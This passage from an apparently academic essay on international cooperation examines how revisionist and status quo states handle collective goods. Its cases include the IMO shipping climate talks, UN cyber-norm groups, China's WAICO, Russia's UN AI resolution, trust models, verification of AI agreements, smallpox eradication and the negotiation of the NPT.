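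By contrast, Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists China, which the White House called revisionist in 2017, among the framework's backers, along with the European Union, Brazil and the small island states. In September 2026 China put forward a proposal on reward payments that reportedly had broad support, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's new tonnage and would profit from replacing old ships. China's support therefore does not prove any attachment to the international order, but it does show that a state dissatisfied with American leadership can still support a collective good from which it profits.

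Delegates ended their talks in London on 4 December 2026 without adopting the plan to decarbonize ships. They took up a weaker text as the basis for further negotiation. It would replace the two tiers of emissions targets with a single curve that splits later, at a date and at levels still to be agreed. It would also let shipowners meet their obligations by investing in projects that earn a return, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. If governments choose this version, they will have to approve it in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The rules would then take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

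Fearon's argument helps explain why even the willing states struggle to agree. Large ships last about 25 years, so a fuel standard adopted now will decide who pays for decades. The Pacific islands originally wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already regard the 2025 framework as a compromise. They would also be hurt most by delay, and Tuvalu is considering a case at the International Court of Justice. Many shipowners also want a single global rule, because they expect a patchwork of regional charges if the talks fail. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, reports that 107 shipping organisations had urged governments to agree on one.

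## Building rival institutions and rival rules

A state that cannot get the rules it wants in one forum may take the problem to another, or found a new one. Morse and Keohane (2014) named this practice "contested multilateralism". They use the term when a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity from an existing institution to another whose rules conflict with the old ones or change them significantly. The coalition still wants states to cooperate through institutions, but not through the original one.

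Morse and Keohane distinguish regime shifting, in which a coalition dissatisfied with an institution moves to an existing forum with a more favourable mandate or voting rule, from competitive regime creation, in which it founds a new one. In both cases, the coalition must first have failed to change the old institution from inside, and it must have a workable alternative. If the other members expect the coalition to leave, they should normally agree to changes that would keep it. Rival forums therefore appear mainly when the other members doubt the threat to leave, or when a state with a veto blocks the change.

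Status quo states also use this strategy, so founding a rival institution is poor evidence that a state is revisionist. In 2008, governments banned cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because they could not get a ban past its consensus rule. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, largely because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power. Morse and Keohane even count NATO's 1999 attack on Serbia as an example, because it challenged the Security Council's monopoly on authorising force.

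### When a second forum adds something

Whether a second institution helps depends partly on the collective good it provides. Money for roads or vaccines adds up no matter who lends it. China opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in January 2016, after the US Congress had delayed a reform giving China more votes at the IMF for five years. Washington had urged its allies not to join, but Britain and Germany did. The new bank made three of its first four loans jointly with older development banks, so it added to their lending more than it competed with them.

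The value of information depends on who shares it with whom. If 100 states warn one another about dangerous AI incidents through a single body, 4,950 pairs of states are in contact. If 40 of them leave for a rival body and the two bodies do not communicate, only 2,550 pairs remain. But if those 40 states would never have joined the original body, the rival adds 780 pairs to the 1,770 among the other 60. A rival body can therefore reduce or expand information sharing, depending on what its members would have done without it. States that belong to both bodies can also pass warnings between the two.

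Rival standards are the most likely to do harm. A company that faces two incompatible safety tests must pay for both or give up a market, and a government that wants to attract companies can adopt whichever test is easier.

A new forum can also make its founder more willing to contribute. In the earlier four-state model, a state that contributed gave up 5 and got back 3, so no state contributed unprompted. When a state contributes through its own institution, success no longer strengthens the order it dislikes, and the state also gains prestige. If that prestige is worth more than 2 to the state, it will contribute without payment. This works only if the prestige comes from results, because a state that gets enough prestige from founding the institution can skip the contribution.

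*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* gives another reason why a split may help in the end. Competing institutions reduce the gains from cooperation at first, but because they are costly, they prove that the dissatisfied states are serious, which gives members of the old institution a reason to accommodate them. The paper examines this argument in development finance and in trade in genetically modified organisms. By the same reasoning, a challenge that costs almost nothing should not persuade the old institution's members to accommodate the states behind it.

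### Two UN groups on cyber attacks

Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. The Assembly later gave the subject to a series of small groups of governmental experts, which decided by consensus. In 2015 experts from 20 states agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group ended in 2017 without a report. Cuba openly rejected language on self-defence and the laws of war, and Russia and China reportedly rejected it too.

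In December 2018 the Assembly created two groups to work on the same subject. Russia proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and won by 119 votes to 46. The United States proposed another expert group and won by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 voted for both. Western governments opposed Russia's text partly because its list of norms altered those agreed in 2015.

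| | Open-ended working group | Group of governmental experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Russia | United States |
| Members | Any UN member state | 25 states |
| Reported | March 2021, by consensus | May 2021, by consensus |
| Main result | Endorsement of the eleven norms in a forum open to every state | Guidance on applying each norm, and recognition that the laws of war apply in armed conflict |

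The split probably caused little delay, since the expert process had already failed in 2017 and a new expert group would have needed about two years anyway. Governments had to pay for two sets of meetings, but the split also let many states that had never sat in an expert group discuss the norms. The American-backed group supplied more detail, which would have been harder to negotiate among all UN members.

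The two processes then merged. In late 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, and the Assembly did not set up another expert group. A second open-ended group, also proposed by Russia, worked until July 2025. It created a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident and agreed on a permanent successor body. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) supported a draft resolution from Singapore that endorsed these results.

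The split brought more states into the agreement but hardly strengthened their commitments. Russia still wants a comprehensive legal framework, whereas Western governments have mostly preferred voluntary norms. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia, which had by then endorsed the norms in both groups. A wider agreement on restraint provides little of the collective good if a leading sponsor of the talks ignores it.

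The two groups are a doubtful case of contested multilateralism as Morse and Keohane define it, because the General Assembly created both and the definition excludes conflict within a single institution. Russia's campaign for a cybercrime treaty fits better. The main existing treaty was the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention. Russia refused to join, objecting to a clause that in some cases lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking its government. In December 2019, Russia persuaded the General Assembly, by 79 votes to 60, to start drafting a new treaty.

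The Western states that had voted against drafting a UN cybercrime treaty took part in the talks anyway. They won some human rights safeguards and a text much closer to the Budapest Convention than Russia's first draft. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. Britain and the European Union signed it in Hanoi the following October, but the United States did not. Human rights groups still fear that governments will use the treaty to pursue their critics abroad. If the opponents had boycotted the talks, they would probably have faced a treaty they liked less, and states would have split into two camps.

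### China's organisation in Shanghai

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points concern spreading AI and its benefits, through computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. One point, on safety, proposes risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems and sharing information about threats. These measures could reduce real dangers, but the plan does not oblige any government, including China's, to adopt them.

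On the same day, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It called the organization an "important international public good" and argued that Shanghai's early lead in AI would help attract resources, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The total of 37 states is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

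Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among WAICO's founders and describes the organization as independent of the UN system. Unlike China, none of these countries has companies that build models close to the most advanced. WAICO could therefore help spread safety practices from Chinese companies to their foreign users, but it has no comparable access to the leading American AI companies.

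WAICO's founding agreement gives it the aim of ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The report does not mention any power to test models, inspect developers or penalise members. In August, SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. At the end of 2026 it was less than six months old, too new to judge by its results. Its contribution to safety will depend on whether it gets testers and access to models, and whether China lets it examine Chinese ones.

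WAICO competes more directly with Western-led forums than with the UN. Its founding agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and at the conference that followed the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping announced in 2023. The Western-led forums include the G7's work on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong. That network is small, but it has carried out joint tests of AI models, which WAICO does not currently offer.

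### What Xi offered in 2026

The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing states at the UN, has 134 members, so each would get fewer than forty places if they were divided evenly, though even that could matter to a ministry with no AI specialists.

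Xi also urged countries to use open-source AI. Later, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Poorer countries would get cheaper models that they could adapt to their own languages, and Chinese companies would gain users and cloud customers.

Xi's offers could make AI safer or more dangerous. Independent researchers can examine a model more thoroughly if its developer publishes it, and trained officials are better able to regulate it. But users can remove a published model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model after somebody finds a dangerous flaw. The offers mainly spread capability, and they would do more for safety if China tested the models for dangerous uses before release and taught the recipients to do the same.

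In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security. The objection was probably aimed at American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. A rule against such controls would benefit Chinese companies directly, whether or not it helped poorer countries. The American controls serve American companies as well as American security, so neither government is neutral about the rules.

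### Russia's resolution at the UN

On 24 November 2026, three days after the conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote in New York was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release dated 25 November, gives the same votes for and against but 47 abstentions.

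Russia presented the draft as support for the UN scientific panel on AI and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant. Its 13 points include respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russian officials stressed other provisions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) lists these as opposition to a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, and wider access to AI for developing nations.

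The draft excludes military uses. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) had already limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. The exclusion is convenient for Russia, which had just resisted rules on autonomous weapons. Russia had also voted in 2025 against a resolution on military AI, together with the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

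Western governments objected mostly to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that Russia's draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The process Ireland referred to may be a review due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the Assembly can then decide whether to continue the terms of reference for the panel and the dialogue.

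Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the West of using tricks to delay important decisions and said that most delegations did not believe Western arguments, according to the Russian news site 72news (2026). The vote does not support the latter claim, since the 79 states in favour were 44 per cent of those that voted or abstained.

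His charge of delay deserves more attention, because governments can hide substantive objections behind procedural ones in New York as well as in Geneva. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on access to AI, both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Russia's draft also sought wider access but divided the Assembly. Western governments may therefore care who sponsors a resolution, just as a revisionist state cares who gets the credit. The comparison is imperfect, because the wording differed and the American government had changed in the meantime.

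Russia's draft would do little for safety even if every state had supported it. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states, and none of the provisions that Russian officials publicised deals with testing models or reporting accidents. The draft would mainly strengthen Russia's preferred positions before the later review. Sponsoring it also required little sacrifice from Russia, so by the signalling argument it should not frighten the Western states into concessions. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Committee drafts usually pass there because the same states vote again.

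### Why developing states want another forum

Developing states had good reasons to seek a larger role before Russia wrote its draft. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that, of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, 118 countries belonged to none and only seven countries belonged to all. A government left out of these initiatives may have to accept standards that others wrote to suit their own companies, languages and laws.

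When the Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance and for help building their expertise, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The group was seeking influence inside a common institution. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, and the European Union welcomed it. Chinese academics also present WAICO as a way to give poorer countries a stronger voice, as in Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), but China, as the organisation's founder, has an interest in describing it that way.

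Brazil's conduct is strong evidence that such states were not simply following Moscow or Beijing. In Geneva, it co-sponsored the proposal for binding rules on autonomous weapons that Russia opposed. Within days it voted for Russia's draft in New York, and it was also a founder of WAICO. Mexico also co-sponsored the Geneva proposal and voted for the Russian draft, but it asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Both governments seem to have judged each text by what it offered them.

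More than fifty members of the Group of 77 did not support Russia's draft, even assuming that every vote in favour came from the group. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries need to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Every additional forum makes that problem worse, since a small foreign ministry may have only one official to cover them all. Travel money and technical staff would therefore give such a country more influence than a seat it cannot fill in another organisation.

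## How fear of a revisionist partner stops cooperation

In the disputes described so far, at least one government wanted something the others were reluctant to give, such as a weaker text or a concession in return for taking part. Cooperation can also fail between two governments that both want it and are content with the international order, because neither can be sure that the other is content.

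### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses this problem, the security dilemma, to explain why even satisfied states fail to reach goals they share. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Jervis thinks Germany's fleet was aimed at Britain, but that the British often overlooked how exposed their navy left Germany.

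A government that is sure of its own good intentions can make the dilemma worse. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. Anyone who reasons this way will overcount revisionist states, since a status quo state that feels threatened will object too.

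Fear harms cooperation most when a state could not survive misjudging its partner. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could wait until a hostile power had shown its aims. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to intervene early in other states, which threatened them. Jervis adds that even a government that trusts its partner today cannot know who will govern that country later, or what they will want.

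### How much trust is enough

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how states could overcome such fears. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, trust is the probability that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. A state with that preference is trustworthy, and one that would rather cheat while its partner keeps its word is untrustworthy.

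Governments often treat a rival's supposed revisionism as a sign that it will cheat, and the examples below assume a revisionist that would. But a revisionist with limited aims may keep a bargain that suits it, and a status quo state may cheat for profit.

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to a trustworthy state, a partner's cheating costs it 5, and refusing the deal leaves it at 0. If t is its trust in the partner, cooperating is worth on average

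3t − 5(1 − t)

which is above 0 only if t is more than 5/8. Two trustworthy states that each put the chance at 60 per cent will both refuse, because the deal looks worth −0.2 to each of them. Both miss a gain of 3, although there is no revisionist in sight.

In practice a state needs still more trust, because even a trustworthy partner may secretly keep its weapons out of fear, which does as much harm as keeping them out of ambition. If a state is 80 per cent sure that its partner is trustworthy, but expects a trustworthy partner to keep its weapons out of fear one time in four, it puts the chance of cooperation at only 60 per cent and refuses to cooperate.

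Verification helps by limiting the loss from cheating. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/4, and a state can cooperate with a partner it considers probably untrustworthy. Jervis notes that breaking a large bargain into small steps has a similar effect, because a cheat can take only a little at each step. Neither method guarantees that the partner's aims will stay the same.

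### Signals that a revisionist would not send

A government can also try to raise its partner's trust, but declarations seldom do so. A revisionist gains at least as much as a status quo state from having its promises believed, so both will make them. Russia gave up nothing by promising support in Geneva while it was blocking the agenda.

A costly signal is an action that a revisionist would lose too much by imitating. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack the West would have been less willing to give up those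 divisions than one that only wanted security.

The concession has to be the right size. Suppose each of two states thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that the other is trustworthy, so they try a small version of the deal first. In the full deal, a revisionist gains 3 by cheating a cooperative partner and 1 if both cooperate, and it loses 5 if its partner cheats. In the trial, all payoffs are smaller by the same proportion. If both states cooperate in the trial, they take this as proof of trustworthiness and go on to the full deal. Otherwise they stop.

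| Trial deal as a share of the full deal | Trustworthy state cooperates | Revisionist imitates, then cheats in the full deal | Revisionist cheats at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| 1/5 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 1/2 | −0.75 | −1.00 | +0.38 |

With a trial of one fifth, a trustworthy state has a 1/4 chance of gaining 0.6 and then 3, and a 3/4 chance of losing 1, so it takes part. A revisionist does better by cheating at once, which reveals that it is revisionist. With a trial of one tenth, the revisionist gives up so little by behaving well that it does so and waits for the larger gain. With a trial of one half, even the trustworthy state finds the risk too great. Kydd argued that a suitable range of trial sizes between these extremes exists however little two states trust each other, although the first deal must be smaller when trust is lower.

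A patient revisionist is more likely to imitate a cooperative state, because it gives more weight to what it can take later. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* adds that a state that reliably rewards cooperation and punishes cheating gives a hostile partner a strong reason to behave well, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose trust starts at 1/2. If revisionists imitate half the time, a cooperative act raises trust to 2/3, which is enough for the full deal. If they imitate four times out of five, trust rises only to 5/9, which is too low. This is a reason for caution about compliance records such as China's, which Johnston examined in 2003.

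Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with players in a laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as he predicted, but the players cooperated much less often than the model implies. Even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, although in theory a smaller first deal should have solved that problem. Governments have intelligence services, so they may read signals better than these players did, but they also have far more to lose if they misread one.

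### Safety research that rivals could share

Cooperating on AI safety exposes a state to exploitation, because the knowledge that makes a system safer can also make it more capable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) describes a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares the risks of joint work in four areas of research. Such work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival's capabilities in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

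| Area of joint work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
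| Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are well suited to cooperation because they mostly record what all parties already know. Verification mechanisms check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and the parties can limit the checks to properties they have agreed to disclose. The main dangers are that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security and that a rival could hide a flaw in the shared tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

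Evaluations are riskier because testing whether a model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon may require the knowledge a state most wants to protect. Testers also use techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own models. A partner could easily use shared computing clusters for other purposes.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not claim to identify the best areas definitively, and they did not compare the benefits. By Kydd's reasoning, cooperation in the safest area is also a poor signal of a partner's motives, because a revisionist gives up almost nothing by agreeing on what to call an incident. A warning line such as the US–China incident channel is a poor signal for the same reason, though it may be useful in an emergency. The case for verification research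 is stronger, because it can reduce the loss from cheating whatever the partner's motives.

Rivals have cooperated on nuclear security and arms control before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which it could do without revealing sensitive details of its weapons. In 1988 the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking compliance with a limit on tests.

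### Checking compliance with an AI agreement

Whether AI agreements can have a threshold as low as in the earlier example depends on what inspectors would have to find. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules on very large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months, and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

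The methods that rely on people would need little preparation, but a loyal workforce or skilled liars could defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called such methods "unevenly mature in practice". Even if the technology worked, a government could refuse it on legal, commercial or sovereignty grounds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets those objections aside and analyses only technical feasibility.

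Limits on research are harder to check than limits on large computing projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, which are advanced AI processors, for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

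Scher lists 28 possible methods, from reviews of training code to sting operations, and warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No government has used this power. It may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a determined state.

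Inspection can also make a state less secure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the state that allows it. In the earlier example, suppose inspection cuts the loss from cheating to 1 but exposes secrets worth 1 whether or not the partner cheats. Cooperation is then worth 2 with a trustworthy partner and −2 with a cheat, so the threshold rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the secrets are worth 2, the threshold rises to 3/4, and the state would need less trust for a deal without inspection.

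Even good inspection may become less useful over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can advance. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, but one that began cheating after two years would need less than six.

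As the time left to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and calls the numbers illustrative, so they are not forecasts. The example shows that two governments could sign a sound agreement in good faith and later lose confidence in it, even though neither had changed its aims.

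### When suspicion is right

A government can also mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. Jervis argues that British leaders made this mistake with Hitler, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. They thought he wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but it left Hitler free to prepare for war.

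The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and cheated on it for most of two decades. The treaty bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. After signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992.

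The cheating proves that American suspicion was justified, but not that the Soviet motive was conquest. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Fear may therefore have helped sustain the Soviet programme, though that does not excuse it. Inspections might have eased that fear as well as exposing the violation.

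Washington could accept the 1972 treaty without inspections because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, which limited what it could lose from Soviet cheating. A government that thinks a secret AI project would give a rival a lasting military advantage would expect to lose much more from cheating. To accept a treaty, it would need either far more trust than the United States had in the Soviet Union or far better inspection than the 1972 treaty provided.

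## When revisionist states cooperate, and how others proceed without them

The Soviet Union made most of the vaccine used to eradicate smallpox while its laboratories were violating the ban on biological weapons. The strong form of the claim about revisionist states would have predicted Soviet resistance to the eradication campaign. The Soviet government wanted to replace the capitalist order, and it had left the World Health Organization (WHO) soon after its founding in 1948, partly in protest at American influence there. Success against smallpox would also bring credit to the WHO, whose largest donor was the United States.

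### The campaign against smallpox

In May 1958 a Soviet delegation attended the WHO's annual assembly for the first time. Its head, the deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide and offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates. The Soviet Union had ended transmission at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov argued that a single global campaign would cost less than vaccinating every population indefinitely, according to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*.

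The idea of eradicating smallpox was older than the Soviet proposal. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* recounts that the WHO's first director-general, Brock Chisholm, had proposed it in 1953 with little success. The Soviet Union added a large gift of vaccine and a determination to raise the subject every year.

The United States was reluctant to support Zhdanov's plan to eradicate smallpox. It was paying for a malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no part, and its delegates stayed silent while others praised the plan. American officials thought that if the Soviets wanted to cooperate on health, they could join the malaria campaign. There was some evidence that each government cared more about credit than about disease. The assembly endorsed smallpox eradication in 1959 but provided hardly any money, so for several years the programme had one medical officer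 in Geneva and four field staff for much of the developing world.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson needed an inexpensive way to show goodwill, and that May he promised American help to end smallpox by 1975. A properly funded campaign began in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. It recorded the last natural case in 1977, and a commission certified the eradication in December 1979.

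The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine directly to affected countries and another 298 million through the WHO, out of roughly two billion used. The United States gave 190 million doses directly and much of the money. Manela puts the international cost of the campaign at $98 million. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* puts the American share at $32 million and says the United States had been spending $15–20 million a year to control the disease at home, so eradication repaid the American contribution in about two years. This is close to Olson's exception, in which one state's own benefit is large enough to justify paying. Neither superpower therefore had much reason to free-ride once it thought the campaign could work.

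Credit was a harder problem than cost. The Soviets regarded the campaign as theirs and objected when an American, Donald Henderson, became its head. Henderson kept giving them credit for starting it, and when some Soviet vaccine proved defective, he settled the matter privately. Manela adds that the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. In the model's terms, this kept s, the boost to the rival's order, low for both. Manela also warns that Henderson's memoir makes the collaboration look smoother than the archives do.

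The rivalry itself motivated some of the effort. The Soviet Union wanted to show poorer countries what its health system could do, and an American official told a domestic audience that disease was a breeding ground for communism. Each government could expect the campaign to help it win the Cold War. A revisionist motive can therefore lead a state to provide a collective good, if the state expects helping to bring it more admiration than success will bring the existing order.

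Soviet cooperation in the campaign was nevertheless a poor guide to the state's intentions elsewhere. According to the history website Not Even Past, a senior official revealed in 1992 that the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon and secretly stored large amounts of it. Such a weapon became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet health ministry had good reasons to want eradication anyway, but a state can help provide a collective good while preparing to exploit it.

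### The superpowers and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was harder to negotiate because the superpowers disagreed about its central prohibition. In December 1960 the United States had proposed a multilateral force, a NATO fleet of missile submarines. A later version would have had crews from several allied countries. The Soviet Union feared that this would give West German servicemen access to nuclear missiles, fifteen years after the Second World War.

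Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, traces the dispute through successive drafts of the treaty. On 17 August 1965 the United States proposed a ban on transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state without them, which would still have allowed a nuclear-armed NATO fleet. The Soviet draft of 24 September would have banned giving such states any share in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, even for soldiers under an alliance's command. The dispute delayed the treaty for almost three years.

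In the autumn of 1966 three American and three Soviet diplomats met in New York to find common wording. The Soviets wanted the text to name military alliances. The Americans said they would not sign a treaty that banned nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which American bombs stayed in allied countries but in American custody. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, then offered a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which each side could read in its own way. By early 1967 Johnson had given up the NATO fleet for good. The two governments submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967 and a joint draft on 11 March 1968. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

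The ambiguity left room for dispute, and Russia has claimed since 2014 that NATO's nuclear sharing violates the treaty. But the compromise postponed that dispute for decades and achieved the Soviet Union's main goal of keeping nuclear weapons out of German hands.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the superpowers to a cartel that protects its market. They argue that each had learned how much trouble a nuclear-armed ally could cause, so the two colluded to force reluctant states to comply. They trace the collusion to France's policies towards NATO and the split between China and the Soviet Union. In an ISSF review forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals, which left each superpower vulnerable to the other.

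Both explanations make the treaty a weak test of the strong claim. The Soviet Union was one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so it was a status quo state on this part of the international order, even though it opposed capitalism. China fits the description of a revisionist better. It tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. The nuclear powers' shared interest may also not last. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that competition among the United States, China and Russia was eroding the cooperation that the treaty had rested on.

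### Japan, Germany and the League of Nations

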